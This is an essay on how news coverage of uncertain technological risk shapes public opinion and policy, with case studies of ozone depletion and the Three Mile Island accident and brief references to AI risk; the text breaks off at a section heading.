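# How news coverage of uncertain technological risk shapes public and policy responses to AI

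## How news coverage reaches opinion and policy

Most people learn about the dangers of a new technology from the news, since they cannot inspect a reactor or measure the ozone layer themselves and few read the research. News coverage therefore influences what the public worries about, how people protect themselves and what governments regulate. Social scientists have studied these links for decades, mostly in elections, foreign policy and industrial accidents. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject for them. Reporters have to cover its dangers before anyone knows how large they are, as they did with ozone depletion, nuclear power, climate change and new viruses.

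Risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm. By that measure, a hazard that kills one person every year equals a hazard with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 10,000 people, since the expected number of deaths is one a year in both cases. Most people do not treat the two alike. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that people also care whether they chose the exposure, whether they can influence it and whether it could end in catastrophe. An uncertain technological risk cannot even be calculated this way, because the probability, the harm or both lack a well-founded estimate.

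One warning about AI is that a future system could escape its makers' control and wipe out humanity. This would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A reporter cannot settle how likely this is by asking the best-informed person. Nothing of the kind has happened, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers disagree about the odds, and some question whether odds make sense here at all. Many of the people who know the systems best also have a stake in the answer, because they work for the companies that build them, compete with those companies, or raise money to study the danger.

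What the resulting coverage contains, how it affects its audience, and what governments do afterwards are separate questions. Writers can use a count of alarming headlines to answer only the first, though they often use it to answer all three.

### Agenda setting

Agenda setting is the tendency of people to think an issue more important when the news covers it more. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named this effect and tested it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. According to *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009), they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also analysed the political news in the outlets those voters used: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek* and the evening broadcasts of NBC and CBS. The issues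 that got the most space, time and prominence were almost exactly those the voters named, in nearly the same order.

In the proposed mechanism, editors have room for only a few stories, and they show how important they consider each one through its placement, headline size and length. Readers see these cues day after day, and those who have no other way to rank distant problems gradually adopt the editors' ranking.

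However, a comparison at one moment cannot show whether editors led their readers or followed them. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, addressed this problem by editing the news themselves. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what looked like the previous evening's newscast on four consecutive days. For some groups, they spliced in real but older stories about weaknesses in American defence. Those viewers ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before the first broadcast and second a day after the last, while the control group's ranking of defence did not change. In a second experiment, stories about pollution had a similar effect. Stories about inflation had none, probably because viewers already gave inflation 18.5 points out of a possible 20. The groups had only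 13 to 15 people each, but random assignment rules out the possibility that viewers' concerns had shaped the broadcasts.

The effect varies from person to person. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs attributes the variation to a "need for orientation", which is high when people find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. The correlation between newspapers' ranking of issues and voters' own ranking was 0.29 among voters with a low need and 0.68 among those with a high need. An unfamiliar technology that might be dangerous should create a high need for orientation, at least among people who think it concerns them. Even heavy coverage has little effect on people who don't think a topic concerns them. McCombs gives the example of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, which American news organisations covered incessantly but most of the public refused to treat as a test of the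 president's performance.

The strength of agenda setting also varies by country. *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (University of Kansas, 2018) reports that Hong Tien Vu and his co-authors compared 16 nations and found that this variation was associated with economic development and media freedom. The outlets that led in 1968 do not necessarily lead now. In *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, Vargo and Guo (2017) found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were more likely to follow partisan websites than to control the agenda in American online news of 2015.

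### Framing

Two newspapers can give a danger the same amount of space but leave readers with different ideas of it because they frame it differently. The standard definition of framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman, quoted in *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004). In his definition, a writer frames an issue by selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent in the text, to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement, a treatment, or several of these.

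Suppose an AI tool misreads a batch of hospital scans. One reporter leads with the tests the vendor skipped, which suggests a remedy in liability law. Another leads with the radiologists the hospital had dismissed, which suggests a remedy in staffing. A third quotes a scientist who says nobody understands how such systems reach their answers, which raises the question of whether companies should build them. All three stories may be accurate, but they put different facts first, and a reader who later hears of a proposed law will probably judge it by the facts they remember.

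Scholars dispute whether framing is a separate process from agenda setting. According to Weaver and his co-authors, Dietram Scheufele holds that agenda setting makes an issue easier to recall, whereas framing changes how people interpret new information about it. In practice the two mix. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 percent to more than a third, although crime rates were falling. Over two and a half years, the correlation between newspapers' crime coverage and public concern was 0.70, and for stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person it was 0.78. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the case does show public concern moving with news coverage and rising while the actual danger fell. More generally, Amsalem and Zoizner's (2020) meta-analysis of framing in politics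 concluded that its effects are real but limited.

### Indexing and the weight of each side

Reporters frame a story largely from what their sources tell them, so the choice of sources matters. Indexing is the tendency of news to keep to the range of views voiced by officials and other elites. Bennett proposed the hypothesis in 1990, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, with government debate in mind. Reporters look for people who can affect the outcome and treat the range of their opinions as the range of reasonable opinion. Outside critics get coverage when they voice something officials are already arguing about, and lose it when the officials stop arguing, whether or not the problem has gone away.

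Bennett tested this on *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, from January 1983 to October 1986. In 2,148 articles and editorials, he and his coders found 1,177 opinions on the policy. Of the 889 in news stories, 604 came from American government institutions and 139 from domestic sources outside government. For three years a coalition in the House of Representatives resisted military aid, and the paper's opinion pages were critical. In spring 1986 the White House began accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the resistance collapsed. Congressional opposition fell from 19 percent of all opinions in the paper to 5 percent around the decisive House vote, and opposition on the opinion pages also fell. The public had not changed its mind, and the Harris poll found an average of almost 60 percent against the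 policy over the period.

This evidence covers one newspaper and one foreign conflict, and Bennett expected the pattern to be most consistent in areas such as military, foreign and macroeconomic policy. *Unamerican Views* (2017), which draws on an international comparison, disputes that the hypothesis holds outside the United States. The hypothesis still suggests that if ministers, company heads and leading scientists agree that a technology is safe, or simply do not discuss it, the news may barely cover a well-founded objection from anyone else. If they disagree in public, coverage focuses on the disagreement. Their disagreement also supplies party cues, which are signs of where a party or leader stands, and supporters and opponents use these to form their own views.

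Reporters who include a view in a story must still decide how much weight to give it. False balance means giving opposing views similar weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one of them. Researchers have measured it in newspaper coverage of climate change. The usual proposed remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter covers the dispute and tells the audience how much evidence and how many experts support each side. Both ideas assume that someone knows which side the evidence or expert opinion favours. When specialists really are split, equal space can be accurate, and the difficulty becomes deciding who counts as a specialist.

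### The social amplification of risk

Agenda setting, framing and indexing apply to any public issue. Kasperson and his co-authors focused on hazards. They wanted to explain why a danger that technical experts rate as minor can cause enormous concern, while people worry little about radon in their homes or drive without seat belts. They called their answer a "fledgling conceptual framework", not yet a theory, and based it on the image of a signal passing through a chain of amplifiers.

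An event, such as an accident or a scientific finding, sends out signals that scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and groups of friends pick up. Each of these "amplification stations" discards most of what it receives, interprets the rest, attaches values to it and passes on an altered message. People discuss the message with those around them, then protest, avoid a product or ignore the matter. Their responses have secondary effects on sales, regulation or trust in other technologies, and other groups react to these in turn. For example, when Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French makers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

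Kasperson and colleagues single out four properties of information that can strengthen a signal: its volume, how much it is disputed, how dramatically it is presented and the symbols attached to it. Debate among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and if they already fear it, the debate is likely to frighten them more. An even-handed report may therefore alarm readers even if its language is neutral. The public response also depends on what an event seems to suggest about the future. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can look like the first of many. Kasperson and colleagues also count the resignation of regulators or company officials "in conscience" among events with high signal value, which the public may take as a sign that managers are hiding something.

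Parts of the mechanism have experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe work by Moussaïd and colleagues, who had people pass a message about a controversial topic along a chain and found that the retelling amplified the risk. But critics have long asked what is being amplified. A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, distinguishes "louder" from "riskier": either the coverage is out of proportion to the danger or the danger itself has increased. Kasperson and his co-authors reject any contrast between true and distorted risk, yet the puzzle they start from is that public concern looks excessive next to an expert estimate. No agreed estimate exists for an uncertain risk, so calling heavy coverage of it "amplified" assumes an answer to the disputed question of how large the risk is. The framework is therefore more useful for finding where messages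 change than for measuring overreaction.

### From coverage to policy, and back

Everett Rogers and James Dearing, whose work Weiss summarises, proposed that researchers track the policy agenda alongside the media and public agendas. The policy agenda is the ranking of issues on which governments act. News coverage can affect it in at least three ways.

The longest route from news coverage to policy runs through voters. Coverage makes an issue seem important, voters start to judge politicians by it, and politicians who want to keep their seats respond. In experiments that support the middle step, Iyengar and colleagues found that viewers gave more weight to problems prominent in the newscasts when they rated the president. But this route is slow, and an issue has to compete with voters' other concerns. A danger that worries most people may show up in opinion polls without changing policy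 if almost nobody votes on it.

Politicians can also act on their beliefs about what voters think, and those beliefs may be wrong. A legislator who sees a week of frightening front pages may infer that the public is frightened and draft a bill before opinion has moved. Bennett's case shows how much politicians' beliefs can differ from actual public opinion, though the pressure there came from presidential rhetoric and paid advertisements, not news. House members gave way on Nicaragua while a steady majority of the public agreed with their original position. They seem to have feared voters' reaction to the charge against them more than they trusted the polls.

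In the third route, news coverage influences officials directly, without first changing public opinion. An official or adviser reads about a danger in an article, then asks about it at a hearing or calls the scientist it quoted. This may well be the shortest route from coverage to regulation on technical subjects, where few voters hold a view. It is also hard to document because opinion polls don't measure it, so historians need memos, transcripts and dates.

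Politicians also influence news coverage, and the coverage that precedes a law is often about the people preparing it. The journalism magazine Nieman Reports (1989) relayed an observation by David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that President George H. W. Bush got less coverage than his predecessor because he did not lash out at opponents and so gave reporters fewer lines to quote. His talk on subjects ranging from homelessness to the environment "attracted little attention". If he had attacked his opponents over the environment, there would have been more stories, and anyone counting them later might have wrongly concluded that the press had put the issue on his agenda.

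Public concern sometimes shapes official risk assessments, which then shape the news coverage that reaches the public. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. Kasperson and his co-authors recount that the agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about them, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. Reporters and politicians then heard about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

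### What each kind of study can show

Because influence runs in so many directions, a study's method limits what can be concluded from it. The most common way to study coverage is content analysis, the systematic coding of news items to measure what they contain. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI as We Describe It* to study 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024 about health uses of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The tone was mostly positive, and the risks mentioned were largely problems of information quality. The data don't measure how the items affected their audiences, so they can't test the paper's opening statement that representation shapes attitudes and behaviour, though it may be true.

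A time-series study also measures the audience, tracking coverage and opinion over weeks or years. It can show whether the two move together and which moves first, but it struggles to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of an event that drives both. Suppose an AI system fails and shuts down hospitals across a country for a day. Over four weeks, starting the week before the failure, one city's newspaper prints 10, 60, 40 and 20 stories about AI, and the share of residents who call AI a serious problem is 12, 20, 17 and 14 percent. The correlation between the two series is above 0.99, but the failure itself could have caused both increases, so the data don't show that the 50 extra stories raised concern by 8 points.

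But patients and their families would have known that the hospitals had closed even without a newspaper. Imagine a second, otherwise similar city where a printers' strike, unrelated to AI, has shut the only newspaper and residents have no other source of news. Concern there rises from 12 to 18 percent. The failure itself therefore accounts for 6 of the first city's 8 points, and coverage for 2. Checking whether coverage or concern rose first would not have exposed the error, because the newspaper reports the failure the next morning and the pollster calls the next week. Coverage would come before measured concern even if it contributed nothing.

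The strike turns the comparison into a natural experiment, a study that uses a near-random difference in exposure to estimate an effect. Real natural experiments are less tidy. A typical one uses the fact that people watch a television channel more when it has a low number in the cable line-up. If the operator assigned the number for reasons unconnected with local politics, researchers can use differences in opinion between towns to estimate the channel's effect. Such studies observe people in ordinary life over long periods, but they depend on luck. They also usually estimate the effect of a whole channel on the viewers it gained through its position, so they provide little evidence about any single story on a single danger. The label can also mislead. Bennett called the collapse of opposition in Congress a change of conditions "in a natural experiment", but a deliberate political campaign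 caused the collapse, and he measured its effect on a newspaper, not on the newspaper's readers.

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a text and compare their answers. This is a common way to test fear appeals, which are messages meant to change attitudes or behaviour by stressing a threat. The method isolates the effect of a wording or frame, but respondents have to read something they might have skipped, usually only once, and tend to be questioned minutes later without seeing a competing account. The New Haven experiments were closer to normal life, with four days of viewing and a day's delay before questioning, but the researchers still asked participants not to watch the network news at home.

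Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, 12.4 percent used survey experiments and 3.2 percent analysed news media. The 3.2 percent figure understates how much research on AI news exists, because they searched for work on public attitudes. A survey can show that the public is worried, but it cannot connect the worry to the news unless it records what respondents read or watched.

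## The ozone layer, 1974 to 1987: coverage that preceded regulation

Ozone is an unstable form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. In the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. They barely react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Howland (2006), in *Good press, bad press*, gives the two reactions that follow:

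Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the second reaction and can destroy more ozone until another reaction removes it from the stratosphere. In 1974 this was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had observed CFCs damaging the ozone layer. But the two most common CFCs last about 60 and 130 years in the atmosphere, so if governments had waited for visible damage, it would have lasted for generations.

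### The spray can

Reporters were slow to take up the idea. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism*, a set of readings for students, describes many of the first articles as "quick blurbs" that often did not mention the study. *Time* ran "Death to Ozone" in October 1974, and by February 1975 *Business Week* was explaining why aerosols were under attack. Coverage had shifted from atmospheric chemistry to a household product. This focus was reasonable, since spray cans accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide. The sitcom *All in the Family* also carried the message, in a scene where Mike picks up Gloria's hair spray and tells her that the can is a killer.

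Molina and Rowland's warning came with a call for a boycott. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), by the environmental policy institute IGSD, charts the impact of both alongside that of the 1987 treaty. Howland quotes the political scientist Helmut Breitmeier, who credits the boycott with a temporary fall in sales of CFC products. In June 1975 Johnson Wax became the first major American company to announce that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols. Giving up CFC aerosols cost shoppers and manufacturers little, because hydrocarbon propellants already existed and some firms had begun to switch before the warning.

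Regulation followed quickly. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. According to History of Information, a reference website, scientists calculated that if CFC production grew by 10 percent a year until 1990 and then held steady, the world would lose 5 to 7 percent of its ozone by 1995 and 30 to 50 percent by 2050. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate substances that threatened the ozone layer. In 1978 the agency banned CFC propellants in nonessential uses, and Canada and Norway imposed their own bans.

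News coverage came first, then a boycott, then a law, which is consistent with coverage having influenced policy through public opinion. Howland describes the 1977 amendment as a response to public concern. But the Academy's report came between the boycott and the ban, and regulators might have acted on it without any boycott. Three countries also banned the same product in the same year, which suggests that the scientific evidence they shared had some influence beyond that of American publicity.

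The chemical industry was trying to influence the news at the same time. In a passage quoted in the source notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a history of climate denial, a public relations man named Makovsky says the industry's campaign was meant to gain time to develop another propellant. Without the campaign, he says, "the ban would have come a lot sooner". He had a professional interest in claiming success, but his account suggests that coverage can delay regulation as well as hasten it.

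Public concern "virtually disappeared" after the ban, according to the *New Yorker* reporter Paul Brodeur, but the danger remained. According to figures in the same notes, CFC use in 1976 was 470,000 tons in aerosols and 350,000 tons in everything else. By 1985 aerosol use had halved, but other uses, including refrigeration, foam and solvents, had grown to 540,000 tons. This growth offset most of the reduction the public had achieved in aerosols, so total use fell only about 5 percent, from 820,000 tons to about 775,000.

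### The hole

Diplomats kept working on the problem while the public ignored it. The United Nations Environment Programme set up a negotiating group in 1981, and in March 1985 20 countries and the European Community adopted the Vienna Convention. It obliged them to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but did not define those measures. That May, the British Antarctic Survey published measurements showing that springtime ozone over its Halley Bay station had fallen by nearly 40 percent.

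Negotiations began before the discovery of the ozone hole, and the convention was already two months old by then. The discovery may help explain why the agreement, which initially had no targets, gained them within two and a half years. Popular accounts often start the political story with the discovery. Moseman, in *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*, calls it a "bolt from the blue" that spurred the international response.

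The discovery did not cause an immediate rush of news either. The earliest article that compilers at Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory found appeared in the *Economist* in July 1985, and the *New York Times* reported the finding in November. The best count of later coverage is a content analysis by Howland and two of his advisers. They searched stories from 1980 to 1987 in the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and United Press International for "stratospheric ozone", "ozone hole" or "Montreal Protocol", and found 90, two-thirds of them from 1987. Coverage that year peaked in March, with results from an Antarctic expedition; in May, with a negotiating session and a dispute in Washington; in September, with the treaty; and in December, with American plans to comply.

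The search terms exaggerate the late surge, since nobody wrote "ozone hole" before 1985 or "Montreal Protocol" before the treaty existed. The sample begins too late to include the spray-can stories of the 1970s, but it gives a fair picture of who spoke and what they said. The coders judged that 79 percent of the 294 arguments they identified supported the treaty's aims. Scientists accounted for 35 percent of the links between an argument and a group, American officials for 29 percent, industry for 10 percent and environmentalists for 3 percent. Ordinary citizens did not speak, but appeared as the people who would get skin cancer. This pattern resembles indexing, except that scientists as well as officials set the range of views in the news.

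The stories included dissent. In 1982 a DuPont scientist cited computer calculations that showed no change in the ozone layer over the next century. In 1987 a Clarkson University professor attributed the Antarctic losses to wind patterns, and two other researchers blamed snowballs from space. Scientists' arguments in the sample nevertheless favoured the treaty by more than two to one. It is hard to say whether that ratio was fair, because the study did not measure what atmospheric scientists believed at the time, and wind and temperature were a respectable explanation for the hole until 1987, when instruments aboard a NASA aircraft detected high levels of chlorine monoxide inside it. The count of opposing arguments is also less reliable than the count of supporting ones. Kappa measures agreement between coders, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. Pairs of coders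 scored only 0.34 to 0.45 for arguments against the treaty and 0.65 to 0.73 for arguments in favour.

Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee's *Sounding the Global Alarm* (1993) examined how environmental issues, including ozone depletion, rose and fell in the US national news. The notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo* draw on the article for three episodes: an EPA draft report on skin cancer in November 1986, a plan by the Interior Secretary to recommend hats and sunglasses, and a decision by McDonald's to stop using CFCs in its foam packaging. All three were actions by organisations rather than changes in the ozone layer. In *American Generation of Environmental Warnings*, Mazur (2009) found a similarly loose connection between coverage and the threat itself in reporting on global warming and bird flu in five English-speaking countries. Coverage of the two rose and fell almost together, and he interpreted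 some of the international peaks as American "media events" with an ambiguous relation to any worsening threat.

The volume of ozone news was a poor measure of the danger. Use of CFCs outside aerosols grew through the early 1980s, when the public had lost interest. News stories multiplied once governments were negotiating and agencies were publishing forecasts.

### What made the danger easy to grasp

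Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, asked why the ozone hole led to some public understanding and concern when climate change did not. He starts from the paradox that as specialised knowledge grows, each person is ignorant of a larger share of it. People therefore need a reason to learn about a scientific problem and an easy way to understand it. He argues that ozone offered both and climate change offered neither. The ozone hole fitted "bridging metaphors", images from popular culture that connect an unfamiliar process to something people already know. People could picture a shield with a hole that let in dangerous rays without knowing any chemistry, and the image was familiar to anyone who had watched a fictional spaceship lose its force field. Ozone also produced what he calls a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk that matters in everyday life.

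This sociological argument compares two issues that differ in far more than their imagery. Josef Hebert, an Associated Press reporter whom Howland interviewed, pointed out that addressing climate change requires people to rethink almost their entire energy structure. Even a perfect metaphor for global warming would not have made coal as easy to replace as hair spray. Scientific certainty does not explain the different responses. In The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018), Sean Davis of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration says that scientists were less sure about CFCs when governments signed the treaty than they are now about greenhouse gases.

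It is also unclear how much people understood. Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools* reports a later survey in which 73 percent of Americans wrongly thought that the ozone hole contributed at least a little to climate change. The Open University finds this belief hard to explain on the surface, because news coverage did not make that claim. The metaphor of a hole may be responsible, since people could naturally suppose that if a hole lets in rays, it also lets in heat. If so, people applied a vivid image of danger from the sky to climate change.

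The personal harm from ozone depletion was skin cancer. In November 1986 the EPA warned that depletion could cause 40 million cases in the United States over the next 88 years, 800,000 of them fatal. Spread evenly, that is about 9,000 deaths a year, which is serious but much less startling. In the stories Howland coded, about 30 percent of the arguments about the nature of the problem concerned the cancer risk to society. Frightening forecasts could also go beyond the data. Early in 1992, after the treaty, NASA warned that a hole might open over the Northern Hemisphere. By late February its satellites showed that ozone-destroying chlorine monoxide had dropped significantly. A NASA scientist told *Reason*, a libertarian magazine critical of regulation, that the agency "really jumped the gun". The magazine's article, *The Hole Story* (1992), linked the timing of the warning to NASA's budget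 request.

In the United States, the simple image, the cancer risk, the named product and the available remedy mostly did not work together, though accounts of the ozone case tend to list them as if they had. Coverage of the spray can and its substitutes came in the 1970s, before there were pictures of an ozone hole. By the time the coloured maps of Antarctica appeared, after 1985, the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols, and the remaining uses were in car air conditioners, refrigerators and industrial plants. The 1978 ban is therefore evidence that a familiar product with a cheap replacement can be enough without a striking image. Readers could act on the story the same day by buying a different deodorant, which made it unusually good efficacy information. Researchers later tested the effects of this kind of message in experiments on climate news.

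### Did coverage produce the treaty?

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels from 1989 and required cuts of 20 percent by 1993 and 50 percent by 1998. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) states that strong public interest in the ozone hole "forced a political response". Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote more cautiously that the American media played an important role in keeping the issue before the public. He also described large media campaigns for a treaty by the US government and the UN environment programme, so some of the coverage credited with producing the treaty was a result of official efforts to secure one.

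Industry changed its position before the heaviest coverage. In 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented some 500 American producers and users, announced that it would support international regulation, and that October DuPont backed global controls. By then, only a third of the stories in Howland's sample had appeared. In a *New York Times* article that November, the Alliance's chairman said the industry would resist "premature, unilateral action" by American officials, which could harm its competitive position. Bills for such action were before Congress, but a treaty would at least bind European competitors as well.

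Earlier coverage may have contributed to this calculation. American companies had good reason to take the threat of a domestic law seriously because they had lost the aerosol market to a domestic ban eight years before. If the news of 1974 and 1975 helped bring about that ban, it also indirectly helped give the industry an interest in a treaty. This is an inference from the order of events and the industry's public statements, and confirming it would require company memos.

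The availability of substitutes explains less about the treaty than about the aerosol ban. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) concludes from the ozone case that profitable substitutes are the best path to ending greenhouse emissions. By 1987 chemists had identified alternative gases for refrigeration and foam, but companies were not yet selling them on a large scale, and DuPont sped up its work on them only in 1988, after the treaty and a further scientific report. Breitmeier argues that DuPont's change of position showed other multinationals that they would need substitutes to keep their market share. Companies thus developed substitutes partly because they expected regulation, and those substitutes made regulation cheap. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so a shift by one could change the plans of the rest.

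Heavy coverage most plausibly influenced policy in May 1987, when some officials in the Reagan administration were trying to weaken the American negotiating position. Newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favoured hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. Members of both parties denounced the idea within days, and a *New York Times* editorial asked whether cows would wear sunglasses too. The officials failed to weaken the American position. Ridicule in the press probably made the weaker position harder to defend, although the State Department, the EPA and many in Congress already opposed it.

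American headlines explain less of what happened in Europe. Britain, France, Italy and Spain were large CFC producers and resisted cuts, while Canada, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland joined the United States in pressing for them. Negotiators had to find terms that both groups would sign, and they did so before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The panel that implicated CFCs "beyond a reasonable doubt" reported in 1988, when the treaty was already awaiting ratification.

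## Three Mile Island, 1979: reporting when the experts did not know

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The plant is on an island in the Susquehanna River, ten miles from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The core overheated, and radioactive gas escaped. Engineers did not establish until the mid-1980s that about half of the core had melted.

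Reporters covering the ozone dispute had time to wait for the next scientific report, but those at Three Mile Island had only a few hours between deadlines. They had three organisations to question: Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant; the state government; and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licensed it. Peter Sandman and Mary Paden went to Harrisburg that weekend to watch the journalists at work and published their account, *At Three Mile Island* (1979), in Columbia Journalism Review.

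### Five days of conflicting statements

Local reporters learned of the accident on Wednesday morning from routine calls to the police, who told them the plant had declared a "general emergency". At the gate, a Metropolitan Edison employee who normally gave tours said there had been a minor accident and refused to answer questions. Most of the first stories repeated what the police and the company said. That afternoon more radiation escaped, and Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told a news conference that the company "has given you and us conflicting information".

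By Thursday the utility, the NRC and Governor Dick Thornburgh agreed that the crisis had passed. J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), uses an assurance from that day, "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site", as a chapter title. Some editors began to wonder whether they had sent too many people to cover the accident.

On Friday morning the plant released more gas, and a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour above the vent stack. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that a release might produce the same figure at ground level. Although the helicopter's reading was not from ground level, they took it as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. After speaking to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The same day,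 NRC officials disclosed that a bubble of gas had formed above the core and that removing it might cause a meltdown. The Associated Press (AP) published a chronology of Friday's official explanations, which had described the release as unexpected, then expected, then unexpected again.

More than 300 out-of-town reporters had reached Harrisburg by Saturday. In Washington, Hendrie suggested that it might be wise to evacuate everyone within 20 miles before engineers tried to remove the bubble. The White House told the utility to refer all questions to the NRC, where Harold Denton became the source for nearly everything. When President Carter toured the control room on Sunday, NRC engineers still disagreed about whether the bubble could explode. By Monday morning the bubble had shrunk from 850 cubic feet to about 50, and Denton said he had not expected it to shrink so quickly.

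### The explosion that could not happen

The fear of an explosion had reached the public on Saturday night. Radiation can split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and if oxygen was seeping into the hydrogen bubble, the mixture might ignite and break open the reactor. Stan Benjamin, who covered energy for the AP in Washington, had a tip about this from inside the NRC. The agency's spokesman, Frank Ingram, confirmed that the bubble contained oxygen and could explode, but said only that this might take several days. Another NRC source told Benjamin's colleague Andy Schneider that it would take two days.

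Benjamin wrote that the bubble "shows signs of becoming potentially explosive", and later pointed out that he had qualified the claim three ways. In three further calls, Ingram and the NRC's deputy director, Edson Case, approved what he had written. His caution did little to calm people nearby. About 20 reporters ran up the stairs to the governor's press office, and the press secretary said they wanted to know whether they should get out.

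Denton came to the newsroom at 9:30 with different figures. He said the bubble was 2 percent oxygen and would become flammable at 8 percent and explosive at 16, which left 12 days. Nobody appears to have questioned this, though simple arithmetic might have given them reason to. If oxygen had built up steadily from nothing since Wednesday morning, the gas would have needed about 11 more days to become flammable and 26 to become explosive, so Denton's figure seems to fit the lower threshold. The AP sent out a story with all three estimates, and its rival United Press International misleadingly told editors that Denton had said there was no danger of an explosion.

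On May 1 the NRC's Roger Mattson told an advisory committee that the staff had "fouled up" and that an explosion had never been possible, because the reactor was not generating oxygen. Sandman and Paden therefore call Benjamin's story entirely accurate, since it correctly reported what the NRC feared, and perhaps entirely false, since that fear was mistaken.

Benjamin had checked the doubtful claim with more people, as reporters do. But checking works only when those people have independent information. Ingram, Case and the anonymous source all relied on estimates from the same agency, so their agreement confirmed what the agency believed but added no evidence about the reactor.

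Sandman and Paden think most reporters missed a bigger story, that nobody knew enough to guarantee the reactor would stay under control. Reporters tend to assume a source either tells the truth or hides it. So for the first three days they treated the contradictions as signs of a cover-up, and once Denton arrived, calm and fairly frank, they decided they had found someone who knew. Yet on Friday night Denton had told them that no reactor had ever suffered such extensive fuel damage. The *Washington Post* and CBS did not report how confused the commissioners had been until mid-April, when the NRC released transcripts of its meetings. In a companion article, Columbia Journalism Review (1979) praised the *Philadelphia Inquirer* for focusing on that confusion in its long reconstruction of the accident.

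### Who was told to leave, and who left

Thornburgh's advice applied to about 3,400 people. A telephone survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles of the plant had left their homes, roughly 40 times as many. Families account for part of the difference, since young children needed someone to go with them. But even if each person covered by the advice had taken four relatives along, the total would have been only 17,000. Geographers call the departure of people from outside the official zone an evacuation shadow.

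News coverage may have prompted some people to leave, but it was not the only possible cause. United Press International reported on Friday that an NRC expert thought efforts to shrink the bubble could cause a meltdown, and Sandman and Paden write that the bulletin provoked a near-panic in Harrisburg. Residents that day also heard sirens, collected their children from closed schools and watched their neighbours pack. Most of the people who left had gone on Friday, so the AP's explosion story came too late to explain most of the departures.

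In the survey, the reasons people gave most often for leaving were that the situation seemed dangerous and the information confusing. These were understandable, because in three days officials had told them that the accident was minor, that it was over, that they should stay indoors and that some of them should leave. A family living six miles away had little reason to trust a boundary drawn at five. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) later argued that residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than by staying, but neither the residents nor the NRC could have known that on Friday.

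### Too few sources and no common measure

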